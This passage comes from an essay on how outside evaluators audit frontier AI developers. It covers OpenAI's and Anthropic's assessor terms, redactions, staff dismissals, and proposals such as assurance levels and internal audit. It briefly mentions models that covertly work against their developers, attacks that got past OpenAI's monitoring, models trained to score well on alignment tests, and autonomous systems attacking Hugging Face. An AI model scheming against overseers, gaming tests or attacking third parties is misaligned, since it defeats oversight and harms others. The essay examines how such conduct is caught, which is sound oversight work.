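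Funding is another weak point. METR and Anthropic are discussing a trial in which nonprofit evaluators would pay their own costs. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support this kind of work, including its funding and independence.

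### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The four have different jobs. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. METR is checking OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misconduct that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026),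 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the published report | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce, but with no results on internal-only models |
| What the company may have removed | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
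| What the assessor may say about it | Whether its findings depended on the redacted material | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's assessors can't publish faults they find in models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters a lot for closure because if OpenAI later releases a repaired version, the public will never learn that there was anything to fix.

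Transluce can, however, give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a route for disputes. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that fails. This is the closest published arrangement to the internal auditor's right to go to the board. But it covers only disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions. None of the published terms obliges OpenAI to answer a finding, accept it or set a date for fixing it.

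Two parts of the programme could serve as retests, although they aren't described that way. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027. Transluce could begin that assessment by checking whether OpenAI has fixed the problems found in the pilot. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. It could rerun the attacks that succeeded last time alongside new ones and publish both results, if OpenAI lets it.

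Inconsistent methods make test results hard to compare, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that the software around a model can affect its performance. An assessor whose access to a particular version ends with the pilot can't rule out that a better result in a 2027 retest comes from a different set-up. Transluce has at least promised to report which access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

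Critics think OpenAI has given evaluators less access than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September, after the company's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

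Four assessors with limited access will learn more than none, and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But a narrow scope limits what they can find. An assessor who can't see internal messages will probably miss one in which an engineer wrote that last month's repair had stopped working.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know that a fix has failed, so an assessor depends on their willingness to talk. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it named its assessors, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

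OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

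Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared and which rules covered it. A company that gives evaluators access to its most sensitive work needs rules on how information is shared outside the company, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But if an employee whose duties include briefing an evaluator can lose the job over how the briefing was done, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will tend to say less, whatever OpenAI's motive.

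Under the new programme, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. Unapproved employees therefore can't confide in the assessors without the company's knowledge. By GAO's standard for testimony, what Apollo learns under these conditions is weaker evidence.

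Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a safeguard for one group of customers a week after the retest, Apollo would have to find the configuration record or ask OpenAI to attest to the change before publishing it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

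There is a fair argument for the rule, because employees can be wrong, and a published rumour would harm the company and the assessor. Auditors generally want to corroborate an interview before relying on it, but corroboration often requires access that OpenAI controls. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

Anthropic's terms are more open on this point, since the company encourages its staff to share information with METR's team. No employee at either company has yet told an assessor under these arrangements that the company misreported a repair, which would be a harder test of the terms.

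### What researchers propose

Cotra thinks much of this discussion of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests.

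This is a serious problem for closure, because without a criterion there is no agreed point at which a finding is closed. METR's disputes with OpenAI over the "High" threshold and with Anthropic over the early warning threshold are examples. Cotra's objection applies less to faults like the leaking filter, where the developer published a number. It also doesn't justify waiting, because a reviewer who records exactly which criterion is missing shows the developer what to supply.

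Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues see this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels require auditors to rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

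The levels describe audits, but they would suit repairs equally well. At the first level, an auditor might close the filter finding based on the developer's test results. At the second, the auditor would run the test with requests the developer has never seen and inspect the release records. At the top levels, the auditor would also need proof that the tested filter is the one customers use. The auditor could record the level with each closure, so that customers would know whether it rests on a statement or a test.

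METR's check on gpt-oss was close to the first level, because METR compared OpenAI's published paper with METR's own list. Its work inside Anthropic is nearer to the second. The upper levels require an assessor to be able to detect a false attestation, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably at a company that controls the computers, the logs and the staff list.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider a narrower kind of review, in which an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. They discuss practical questions, including who should do the review, what to disclose, and how the findings could guide decisions on development and release. For each question, they offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options that a company could choose from.

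This solves part of Cotra's problem because the framework supplies the criterion. It is also the task that Illinois will give to auditors from 2028. Closing a finding would take fairly ordinary evidence. For example, if the framework requires a test before each release, the reviewer would ask for the records of the next few releases. But since the developer picks the option, it also picks how much a finding can hold up a release. The developer can also edit the framework, so a reviewer should check the repair against both the current version and the one in force at the time of the finding, and report any difference.

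Internal audit could handle the routine work between outside reviews. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett (2023) argues for a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It could identify weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that management can capture such a team, and that its value depends on whether its members can spot bad practice.

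If an internal audit team followed the profession's usual rules, every finding would have an owner and a deadline, including findings from METR or Transluce, which otherwise no one inside the company is permanently responsible for tracking. Internal auditors can watch a safeguard operate every day, so they would have better evidence of a repair than an outsider would, but that evidence would be less credible because they work for the company whose repair they are judging.

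The whistleblower role might be the most useful part. An engineer at OpenAI could report a failed repair to internal audit without sharing anything outside the company, and so without the risk that the three dismissed researchers ran. The outside assessors could then ask to see internal audit's list of open findings and compare it with their own.
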